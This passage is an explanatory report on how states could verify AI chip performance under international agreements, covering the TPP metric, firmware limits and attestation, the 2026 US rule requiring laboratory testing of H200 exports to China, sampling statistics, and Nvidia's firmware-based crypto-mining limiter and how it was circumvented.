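# Verifying the Claimed Properties of Deployed AI Chips for International Agreements

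## What an agreement would need to know about a chip in use

AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of these chips running together for months, and use thousands more to serve the finished models to users. The chips are physical objects, few companies can make them, and no large AI system runs without them. Several groups of researchers have therefore proposed that if governments ever agree to restrain AI development, they do so partly by counting and limiting chips.

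Such an agreement needs verification, a way for each state to check that the others are keeping to the terms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, uses the computer security terms "prover" for the party that makes a claim about its own conduct and "verifier" for the party that checks it. Rival states would normally each play both roles.

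Counting chips is easier than verifying what they can do. A deployed chip is installed and running at its owner's site, no longer in its maker's possession, and its capabilities depend partly on software that someone can replace. A verifier who has counted every chip in a data centre still has to find out how fast the chips are and whether new software could make them faster.

### The properties and what sets them

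The peak computing rate is the number of arithmetic operations a chip could complete each second if nothing slowed it down. Programs usually run below this peak, often because of limits on memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between the chip and its memory) or memory capacity (how much data that memory can hold). Interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters most in training, where thousands of chips must keep sharing partial results. For its H200 data-centre chip, the US designer Nvidia advertises 141 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, and 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, its link between chips, plus 128 gigabytes per second over the ordinary connection to the rest of the server.

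An agreement would need to define the line between memory and interconnect carefully, since a designer could place memory outside the chip's package and reach it over a link. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US export control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, counts any bandwidth between a chip and its memory as memory bandwidth if it does not count as interconnect bandwidth. The rule excludes traffic between chips inside one package from interconnect bandwidth.

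The peak rate is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each completes per clock cycle, times the clock speed. The silicon fixes the first two, because nobody can add arithmetic units to a finished chip. The maker can permanently turn off some of the units at manufacture by setting fuses, which are one-time switches. Firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and sets its clocks, limits and enabled features, controls the clock speed. The driver, the program on the host computer through which other software uses the chip, can request different settings within the range that the firmware allows. Designs differ, and one maker may put into firmware a limit that another would put into fuses, but the usual division is roughly as follows.

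| Property | Silicon and packaging | Fuses | Firmware and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak computing rate | Number and width of arithmetic units | Units switched off for good | Clock speed; power and temperature limits |
| Memory capacity | Memory built into the package | Memory switched off for good | Share of memory open to programs |
| Memory bandwidth | Number of connections to memory | Connections switched off for good | Memory clock |
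| Interconnect bandwidth | Number of links and their top speed | Links switched off for good | Links in use and their working speed |

Power and temperature in the building also affect a chip's speed. Nvidia lists the H200's power limit as "configurable", up to 700 watts, and a chip with a lower limit runs heavy work at a lower clock speed. Heat has the same effect. Baker and colleagues cite a report by Meta that its training speed varied by one to two per cent with the time of day.

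### Total processing performance

When the United States began to restrict exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, it needed a single figure for a chip's peak rate. Its first measure multiplied trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Exporters objected that the rule did not define an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Officials agreed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and replaced the measure with total processing performance, or TPP.

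The current definition stands in the control-list text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, D = A × B + C. The factor of 2 follows the data-sheet convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure a maker advertises. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. An exporter adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, takes the highest total. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a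 TPP of 4,800, the threshold for the strictest category of control.

TPP is also based on a chip's speed on dense data, where it performs every multiplication. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and their makers advertise the higher speed this allows when many of the inputs are zeros ("sparse" data). Nvidia's headline figures for the H200, 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits, assume sparsity, and the dense rates are half of them. The dense rates give 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 at 16 bits. The ordinary 32-bit rate of 67 trillion gives only 2,144, which is too low to affect the chip's TPP.

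The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case export licences to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP would be 31,664, over the limit, if it were calculated from the sparse figures. The Bureau also names AMD's MI325X as under both limits. If that is right, the MI325X's dense 16-bit rate must be below 1,312.5 trillion operations per second (1,312.5 × 16 = 21,000).

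These calculations rely on the manufacturer's own claims. The definition calls for the theoretical maximum, and the exporter uses the highest value stated in the manufacturer's literature. This works fairly well for chip sales because a vendor has little reason to understate its product's performance, but under a treaty that caps computing power, the chips' owner would have a strong reason to understate it.

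### Floors and ceilings

A buyer who wants to know that a chip reaches a certain speed can run a benchmark, a standard task that measures speed, and one success is enough. A verifier who wants to know that the chip cannot exceed that speed can't settle the question this way. A result just under the limit could come from a chip that can go no faster, but it could also come from a faster chip if the benchmark is poorly written or the firmware is temporarily limiting the chip's speed.

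Let r(f, p, e) be the speed of a chip with firmware f, running program p, in physical conditions e. The chip's capability R is the largest value of r over every firmware, program and set of conditions the owner could bring about. Each test measures one value of r, which is at most R. More tests can therefore raise the known lower bound on R, but no number of tests can establish an upper bound unless the verifier has a separate reason to think that the untested combinations are no faster than the tested ones.

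Even when the parties are honest, a test can show much less than a chip can do. Baker and colleagues note that AI training commonly reaches around 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical peak, so a realistic workload can leave half of the capability unmeasured. A prover under a cap also gains from a poor score, whereas one who has promised a minimum will tune the test to go well. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the basic difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

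A verifier has to work out the upper limit on a chip's operations per second from how the chip is made. The chip's arithmetic units limit how many operations it can perform per clock tick, and its circuits limit how fast the clock can run. Baker and colleagues see two ways to find this limit when the maker's claims cannot be trusted. A verifier could compare the new chip with known ones, which gives an approximate answer, or scan a sample of chips layer by layer to work out the operations per tick and then measure the clock speed independently.

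Export law already contains a small ceiling argument of this type. A contract chip manufacturer, or foundry, can clear a chip by showing that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Instead of counting them, the foundry may multiply the chip's area by the greatest number of transistors per square millimetre that its process can print, which may give far more than the true number. If this figure is below the threshold, the true number must be too, and no firmware can alter it. The method clears small chips but leaves undecided the large ones that an agreement would care about. The reasoning still suits a cap, because the method can only overestimate the count and so never clears a chip that is over the threshold.

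Understating a chip's peak performance can also undermine checks that cover many chips. Several proposals rely on compute accounting, which means checking that the declared uses of a set of chips add up to all the computing they could have done. If the chips can do twice what the prover admits, a month of declared work may take only two weeks, leaving two weeks for undeclared work that the accounting would miss.

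### Firmware, roots of trust and attestation

If a chip's limit is set in firmware, it depends on which firmware the chip is running. Some firmware is in read-only memory and cannot be changed after manufacture, but the maker can update the rest. Many chips have secure boot, which is intended to block firmware that lacks an approved signature, and approval usually comes from the vendor. Makers treat performance figures as provisional. AMD (2026), for example, publishes its export figures for server processors with a notice that firmware upgrades, among many other things, may make the figures inaccurate. The notice is standard legal language and not an admission about any particular product, but it is accurate.

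A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds its secret key and on which every later security check depends. The chip signs messages with the key, and an outsider with the matching public key can verify that they came from that chip. This works only while the key stays secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign false messages elsewhere. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's roots of trust and related data-protection features. They add that a hardware flaw, unlike one in updatable firmware, typically cannot be repaired after manufacture.

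Attestation combines the two. The device signs a report of its identity and the software it started with, and the verifier compares the report with a reference measurement, the known-good fingerprint of that firmware. Nvidia offers such a service for its data-centre chips. If the signing key is secure and the reference is trustworthy, a match shows which firmware started on which device. The report does not include the chip's speed. To establish a ceiling on speed, the verifier must also know what that firmware permits on that silicon and have some assurance that the same firmware stayed in place after the report. Baker and colleagues treat this last requirement as a separate problem and discuss several candidate solutions, including secure counters on the chip and outside sensors.

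### Whom the verifier can believe

How much of this evidence is usable depends on who might be lying. In the mildest case, the verifier distrusts only the operator, the company or agency running the chips. An American verifier looking at Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre would be in this position. The verifier could trust Nvidia's specifications, signatures and reference measurements, and would only need to check that the chip in the rack was the one Nvidia made, with approved firmware and no physical interference. Several hard problems then disappear. As Baker and colleagues point out, the verifier does not need to compare the silicon with its design if the designer is reliable, or use outside sensors to estimate computing work if the chip's own performance counters are reliable.

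A verifier that also distrusts the designer must allow for false specifications. It must also allow for approved firmware that contains a faster mode, which even a perfect attestation would not reveal. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create the reference measurements jointly, by emulating a compliant start-up on equipment that protects the prover's secrets, and that the verifier would need a way to revoke the designer's authority to sign updates. An independent manufacturer still helps, because it knows what it printed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's transistor rule relies on manufacturers in a similar way. It has foundries presume that an advanced chip is over the export threshold. A designer that is neither approved nor authorised cannot overturn this presumption with its own data sheet, but the foundry can by attesting to a low transistor count.

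A verifier is in the worst position when a chip's designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user all act for one state. Baker and colleagues take this as the scenario that international agreements have to withstand, and a large fraction of the computer-security experts they interviewed remarked on how far it departs from the threats they usually study. Most commercial security relies on trusting some party in the chain, and here the verifier can trust none of them. In a reciprocal agreement between the United States and China, both sides would very likely face this problem. Beijing has as little reason to accept a report from an American data centre signed by Nvidia as Washington has to accept a report from a Chinese one signed by Huawei, the leading Chinese designer. Governments can partly compensate by negotiating terms that no customer could demand, such as inspectors on site and the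 right to take away sample chips.

### The agreements that would use such checks

Proposals in this field that limit chip speed do so as a means of controlling what people do with AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, gives three example goals, one of which is to verify that no data centre is carrying out a training run above an agreed size. The verifier would first set aside the sites whose chips could not support such a run, and then check what the remaining sites are doing. Setting a site aside means claiming that its chips, even at their maximum performance, are too few or too slow for such a run and will stay so.

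Scher and Thiergart also favour a direct cap on interconnect bandwidth. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything outside, fast enough to carry a chatbot's text answers but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange during training. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology, and the verifier would need access to the hardware but not to any code. Of the properties in the table above, this may be the easiest to limit physically, because the limit can be built into cables and switches outside the chip, where an inspector can see it.

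The RAND paper covers a wider set of rules, on the models, data and code involved in large-scale AI work, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips running for months. It describes six largely separate layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chip, two use devices attached outside it (network taps, and sensors for things like power draw), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). The on-chip layer depends directly on secure boot and signed reports. The power-sensor layer needs the peak computing rate, because the verifier must convert hours of chip time into operations. Baker and colleagues judge the security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust. Fixing this could be very expensive. In their example, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

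Harack and colleagues sort possible agreements into five families and estimate which of them states could verify now and which after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They could also verify a transfer of AI chips from one state to another, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. The receiving state only needs to know that the chips are at least as good as promised, which an ordinary benchmark can show. States could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres, but could after five years if they install purpose-built verification hardware and set up a data centre that both sides have checked. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify after five years, for political as much as technical reasons.

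The five-year estimate is a judgement that assumes an effort no government has publicly begun on the scale required. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research first, although inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if states let them in. According to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of that work, current chip security is not meant to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's key.

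As of December 2026, no international agreement in force limits AI computing power and gives its parties the means to verify the limit. The United States and China held talks on AI in the autumn of 2026, but these have produced no published agreement with terms for checking chips. At the national level, the January 2026 U.S. export rule requires independent testing of a chip's performance before its export to a Chinese customer can qualify for case-by-case review. A laboratory in the United States does this testing before the chip is deployed.

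## The US rule that laboratories must test H200 chips before export to China

US export law normally relies on a chip maker's own performance figures. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also required an outside laboratory to confirm those figures for one class of sales to China. Before that date, BIS reviewed applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip is under the rule's two ceilings (a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second) and the exporter meets a list of conditions, including the laboratory test.

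The change applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. License applications to ship these chips to China from a third country, or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere, still face a presumption of denial.

### What the exporter declares

An applicant must give BIS five figures for the chip: TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity inside the chip's package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. The applicant must also explain any change to the model's specifications since launch or since earlier shipments, so a seller could not alter a product for the Chinese market without disclosing it.

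The remaining conditions concern quantities and customers. The combined TPP of the chips sent to China may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, and that no military or weapons programme will use the chips. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any remote users in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The exporter depends on the Chinese buyer for much of this information. BIS promises to check the relevant certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate".

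An applicant does not need a test result when it applies. It can commit to submitting the laboratory's certificate before export, so BIS can grant a licence before the chips are tested.

### What the laboratory confirms

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it. It must test the chips on US customs territory. It may not own a stake in the buyer, exporter or any other party to the deal, or gain from the export beyond its testing fee. It must also have the expertise to judge whether the exporter's claims are accurate.

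The exporter picks the laboratory and gives BIS its name and US address. BIS did not set up an accreditation procedure or a list of approved laboratories, but it can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, for example in a letter to the exporter. The exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it notifies BIS of a replacement. Like a company auditor, a laboratory that hopes for repeat business has some reason to keep the exporter happy, and BIS's power to withdraw its qualification has to offset that incentive.

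The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are "at or below" the figures in the application. This requirement omits peak power, the fifth declared figure. The laboratory's general duty to check the exporter's claims may cover it, but the wording is ambiguous. Before any export, the exporter must obtain a certificate that the capabilities and functions described in the application are accurate, and send it to BIS.

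The regulation requires a laboratory to review every shipment. In the explanatory text before the rule, BIS allows the laboratory to test a representative sample from a batch rather than every chip, and lets the laboratory choose the sample. This is a sensible precaution, because an exporter could choose chips that would pass.

BIS does not prescribe a test method. The rule sets no benchmark, margin of error or minimum sample, and it does not define a batch, so two laboratories could both comply while doing very different amounts of work. It also does not mention firmware or require the certificate to identify individual chips by serial number.

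### Testing a claim of "at or below"

The laboratory must confirm that a chip's performance is "at or below" a ceiling, which a benchmark alone cannot do. Suppose that a laboratory's benchmark reaches 75 per cent of a chip's peak. A genuine H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would score 11,874, and a chip at the 21,000 ceiling would score 15,750. Both scores are below the declared 15,832, so a laboratory that only compared its result with the declared figure would pass both chips as H200s.

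A competent laboratory would probably notice the difference. The rule covers only chips already on the American market, so the laboratory can buy an ordinary H200 and run the same benchmark on it. The chip at the ceiling would score about a third higher than the ordinary H200. BIS does not require this comparison, but it would catch the simplest fraud, which is passing off a faster chip as an H200.

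The comparison would not reveal an undeclared capability that the reference chip shared, such as a faster mode that the maker had left locked in every unit it sold. To rule that out, the laboratory would need to know the chip's design, which it would normally have to learn from the maker.

Nvidia has little reason to hide such a thing in the H200, which is well under both ceilings. To push an H200 past a TPP of 21,000, an owner in China would have to run its arithmetic units about 33 per cent faster than specified, assuming that Nvidia disabled any spare units permanently and not in firmware. That is a large increase for a finished chip, and power and heat would both limit it. The H200's margin below the ceiling therefore gives more protection than the test does. However, a small rise in clock speed after delivery would take a chip declared at 20,900 over the ceiling.

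### How many chips to test

Suppose that a fraction f of the chips in a batch do not conform, perhaps because someone has mixed a faster model in with the H200s. A chip drawn at random conforms with probability 1 − f. If the batch is much larger than the sample, the chance that all n sampled chips conform is close to (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one non-conforming chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

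| Non-conforming share of batch | 10 chips tested | 30 tested | 100 tested | 300 tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one non-conforming chip, the laboratory needs to test roughly 3/f chips, where f is the non-conforming share of the batch. That is 29 chips if the share is 10 per cent, 299 if it is 1 per cent and 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent.

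The size of the batch makes little difference to the chance of detection. If a batch of 1,000 contains ten non-conforming chips, a random sample of 100 has a 65 per cent chance of including at least one. The formula gives 63 per cent because it allows the same chip to be drawn twice. A few hundred tests can therefore be enough for a very large shipment, provided the laboratory draws at random from all of it.

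How many chips the laboratory needs to test depends on how many hidden faster chips would matter. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that the cap would let China buy up to 850,000 H200s. If 1 per cent of those were really faster chips, there would be 8,500 of them, enough for a serious training run, and a random sample of 299 would very probably include at least one. If only 0.1 per cent were, finding one would take ten times as many tests, but the 850 faster chips would also be much less useful to their owner. Because the laboratory must review each shipment, a seller would gain nothing by putting all the faster chips in one delivery, where they would make up a larger share and be easier to find.

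The formula also assumes that the test recognises every non-conforming chip. If it recognises only a share s of them, f becomes f × s. With f at 1 per cent and a test that misses half of the bad chips, a sample of 299 has a 78 per cent chance of finding one, instead of 95. In the worst case, every chip of a model has an undeclared capability, so f is 1. Testing a single chip would then be enough if the test could expose the capability. Otherwise s would be zero, and testing the whole shipment would find nothing. The rule's lack of a test method therefore seems a more serious gap than its lack of a sample size. No sample can detect firmware that an owner installs after delivery, because every chip conforms on the day of the test.

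### What has happened since January 2026

Companies exported almost no chips under the rule in its first six months. In early February, the government was ready to let the Chinese internet company ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia had not accepted the proposed conditions on customer checks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Later that month, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese customers. Reuters' *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026) attributed the delay to the guardrails in the process.

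By spring, officials and Nvidia were giving accounts that were hard to reconcile. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Beijing had not let Chinese companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic suppliers. A month earlier, Nvidia had said it already had orders and export licences for several Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware also noted reports of a bottleneck at BIS, where Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler was reportedly reviewing each application himself (*U.S. commerce secretary says Nvidia still hasn't sold any H200 AI GPUs*, 2026). In May, Senator Chris Coons's office published a letter pressing Lutnick for clearer answers on what BIS had licensed and what Nvidia had shipped (*Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*, 2026). TechRepublic reported in mid-May that about ten Chinese buyers,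 including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had been licensed but that nothing had been delivered (*US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026).

The first confirmed exports came to light on 14 July. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "minimal" and "very few". He did not give a number. The same day, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and two other Chinese firms had also received approval to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

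If the exporters followed the rule, a laboratory certified those first shipments. The laboratory's name does not appear to be public, and neither does any certificate, sample size or description of the tests. The exporter has to report the laboratory's name to BIS, but nobody has to publish it. Officials and reporters described customer checks, slow licensing and Beijing's reluctance as obstacles, and rarely mentioned testing. So few chips have shipped that there is no evidence yet on how well the laboratories do their work.

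BIS revised its chip controls again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November. The rule mainly restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. It also extends licence requirements to five more countries and gives chip factories fewer ways to clear chips for certain designers, which narrows the transistor-count exemption described in the previous section. Neither the bureau's summary nor the overview in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists any change to H200 reviews or laboratory testing. However, the rule amends the two parts of the regulations that contain the H200 policy and its conditions, so it could include a smaller adjustment to them.

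### The government's case and its critics

The administration defends the rule as a way to allow sales to China under controls. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release for the January rule, Kessler argues that selling the H200 on these terms "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, and others in the administration argued that Huawei and other Chinese designers would have less reason to redouble their efforts to catch up if Chinese customers could buy American chips. BIS says the laboratories will give unbiased results because they have no ties to manufacturers or suppliers. The press release describes the testing as a check on the product's "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance figures for the laboratory to confirm.

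Most critics object to the number of chips and to what happens to them in China, and say little against the testing itself. Egan and Sanders estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 per cent of them to American customers, and take half of those American sales to reach their figure of 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, more than twice their estimate of China's domestic output for 2026. They call the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China or give a prohibited user remote access. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, goes further in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), treating even small sales as a serious risk.

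*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that BIS has almost no leverage after delivery because the H200 has no remote off switch. The usual penalty, refusing further sales, means little to a buyer who has already obtained hundreds of thousands of chips in one purchase. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) similarly expect the controls to depend on how credibly anyone can audit them inside China, where American influence is limited.

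These objections are weakest against the laboratory test, which takes place before the chips leave the United States, while the exporter still needs permission to ship. If the chips fail, the exporter loses the sale, and BIS can enforce that without cooperation from anyone in China.

The testing requirement also has a financial purpose. On 14 January, the day after BIS announced the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff that covers the H200 and the MI325X. These chips are made outside the United States, and the US Constitution does not allow the government to tax exports. Requiring a test in the United States brings the chips into the country, where the government can charge the tariff before they go on to China. CNAS describes the requirement as both a layer of independent verification and a plausible way around the ban on export taxes. Tang and Tran present it only as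 a means of collecting the tariff. IAPS doubts that the arrangement would survive a court challenge and estimates that it could raise at most about $6.75 billion, based on $7,500 for each of 900,000 chips.

The two purposes are compatible but require different standards of testing. The government collects its 25 per cent however long the laboratory spends testing a shipment. That may help explain why BIS specified in detail where the testing must happen and who may do it, but not how to do it. BIS might also have wanted to leave the method to specialists, since this was the first rule of its type.

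### The rule as a model for an agreement

An agreement could borrow several parts of the rule. The rule requires a company to let an outsider measure its chips against figures the company declared in advance, and it makes the sale conditional on the result. The outsider chooses the sample and also checks interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, which the rule does not cap, so BIS would get a fuller record of the product than it needs to enforce the two ceilings.

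The parties to this check are very different from those in an agreement between rivals. The US government is the verifier, and the prover is an American exporter that is subject to American courts and sells a well-known product. The Chinese buyer does not have to prove anything about the chips' performance, and the Chinese government has no role. If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap the computing power of each other's data centres, Beijing could hardly accept a certificate from a laboratory that must be American, that an American company hired and that BIS can disqualify without giving a reason. Both governments would need a say in choosing the laboratory and the method, and they would have to disclose the method at least to each other.

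The rule also applies only to exported chips. Chips that Nvidia sells to American data centres need no such test, and neither do chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make for use in China. An agreement would have to cover both groups, and the Huawei chips have no export licence that could require testing.

The rule's main limitation is that it requires testing only before delivery, with the firmware installed at the time. A firmware update, a different power limit or a physical modification could later change the chip's capability from what was declared without invalidating the certificate. Because the certificate need not list serial numbers, an inspector who later found an H200 in a Chinese data centre might be unable to tell whether it came from a tested batch. Knowing where exported chips end up is a separate problem, which Congress has tried to address with proposals for location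 checks.

The November rule applies to chips after installation. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up over a data centre or a group of linked ones, which is about 758 H200s at their declared performance. The owner or operator of an overseas data centre may need a licence if it begins to supply that much computing to Chinese companies, even years after the chips arrived. The rule's main provisions do not require any measurement and rely on the maker's specifications for each chip's performance.

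## Nvidia's mining limiter, a performance cap held in firmware

Tests before delivery cannot show how long a firmware limit will last once the chip's owner wants to remove it. From February 2021 to October 2022, Nvidia used a firmware limiter to slow Ethereum cryptocurrency mining on its consumer graphics cards. It soon began to label the limiter "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR.

### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

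In early 2021, Ethereum paid people called miners to run a repetitive calculation, and a graphics card's income rose with its hash rate, the number of these calculations it completed per second. A single RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day. Smith and Cutress (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, on the technology site AnandTech, that miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors, and that shops had few left for gamers.

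Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 went on sale. According to the company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), the card's driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent. Games and most other programs would still run at full speed. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP, which had no display outputs.

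Smith and Cutress pointed to a commercial motive. When the previous mining boom ended, used mining cards flooded the market and hurt Nvidia. Cards that cannot drive a screen would not be resold to gamers, so Nvidia had an interest in selling separate cards to miners and gamers, although in the short term it could sell every card it made to either group.

Miners could most obviously try to get around the limiter by swapping the driver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter* (2021) reports that Nvidia spokesperson Brian Del Rizzo said on Twitter that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the card's BIOS (its firmware) and the silicon prevented anyone from removing the limiter. The card checked Nvidia's cryptographic signature on the BIOS and the driver, so it would reject a version that an outsider had altered. Smith and Cutress doubted that this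 would last, because miners had a strong financial incentive and a single driver without the limit would work on every RTX 3060.

### From launch to removal

Nvidia itself released that driver, version 470.05, in March 2021, less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale. It went to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme. The driver lacked part of the limiter code, and the hardware sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase confirmed that the card could now mine at full speed. Nvidia said that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

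Withdrawing the driver did not solve the problem, as Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. The cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, and too many people already had copies for Nvidia to stop them from sharing it. The mistake could have been worse, because the driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

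On 29 April, Nvidia released a driver with an updated limiter and made it the minimum version for RTX 3060 cards shipping from mid-May. The new cards would refuse the March driver, which cards already sold could still use. Nvidia did not say how it enforced the minimum. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) made an educated guess that Nvidia had blown one or two fuses in the new chips so that they would reject older firmware, and that the newer firmware would reject older drivers. Nvidia sold the revised cards under the same name with no distinguishing label.

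In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. These models had first gone on sale without it, so card makers put a "Lite Hash Rate" label on the box and in shop listings for the new cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Nvidia did not limit cards that people had already bought. Smith and Cutress had explained why in February, noting that owners could keep their old drivers.

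Later versions of the limiter took longer to defeat. On 7 May 2022, almost a year after the labelled cards began to ship, the mining software company NiceHash announced that it had restored full Ethereum mining speed on some of them. It was the first to do so, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022), which cited Forbes. By then Nvidia had put a third version of the limiter on two cards, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. NiceHash raised their mining speed from roughly half of full speed to about 90 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

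Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose. A month later, Nvidia removed it in an ordinary driver update, version 522.25. The release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test on Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with a nearly identical algorithm, in which the new driver raised an RTX 3080 Ti from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes per second. The limited card had therefore been running at about 73 per cent of its full speed rather than the announced 50, perhaps because the mining program already got around part of the limit.

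### Limits in firmware and limits in silicon

In PC Gamer's test, a file that anyone could download made the card more than a third faster without any change to the hardware. Nvidia's limiter had left every circuit working and slowed the card only while the software detected Ethereum mining.

By contrast, firmware cannot reconnect circuits that the maker has cut off with fuses. It also cannot restore circuits that the designer left out, such as the display outputs on Nvidia's mining cards.

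However, a limit that uses fuses is not always enforced by hardware. If Smith's guess about the revised RTX 3060 is right, the fuses recorded only the oldest firmware version the card would accept, and the mining limit was still enforced in software. A chip might also store its top clock speed in fuses and rely on firmware to enforce it. A verifier who learns that a limit uses fuses therefore still has to find out whether the fuses disable circuits or only store a setting.

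The number of chips an owner can unlock at once matters a great deal for an agreement. Suppose that defeating a limit costs F once, plus c for each chip, so that unlocking N chips costs F + cN. For a software limit, c is close to zero. If F were $10 million, an owner of 100,000 chips would pay $100 per chip, about a third of one per cent of the $30,000 chip price in the RAND paper's example. To undo a fuse, the owner would have to alter the silicon of each chip, so c is large and may exceed the price of a new chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, likewise prioritizes blocking attacks that are cheap to repeat across thousands of chips.

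### The chips Nvidia cut down for China

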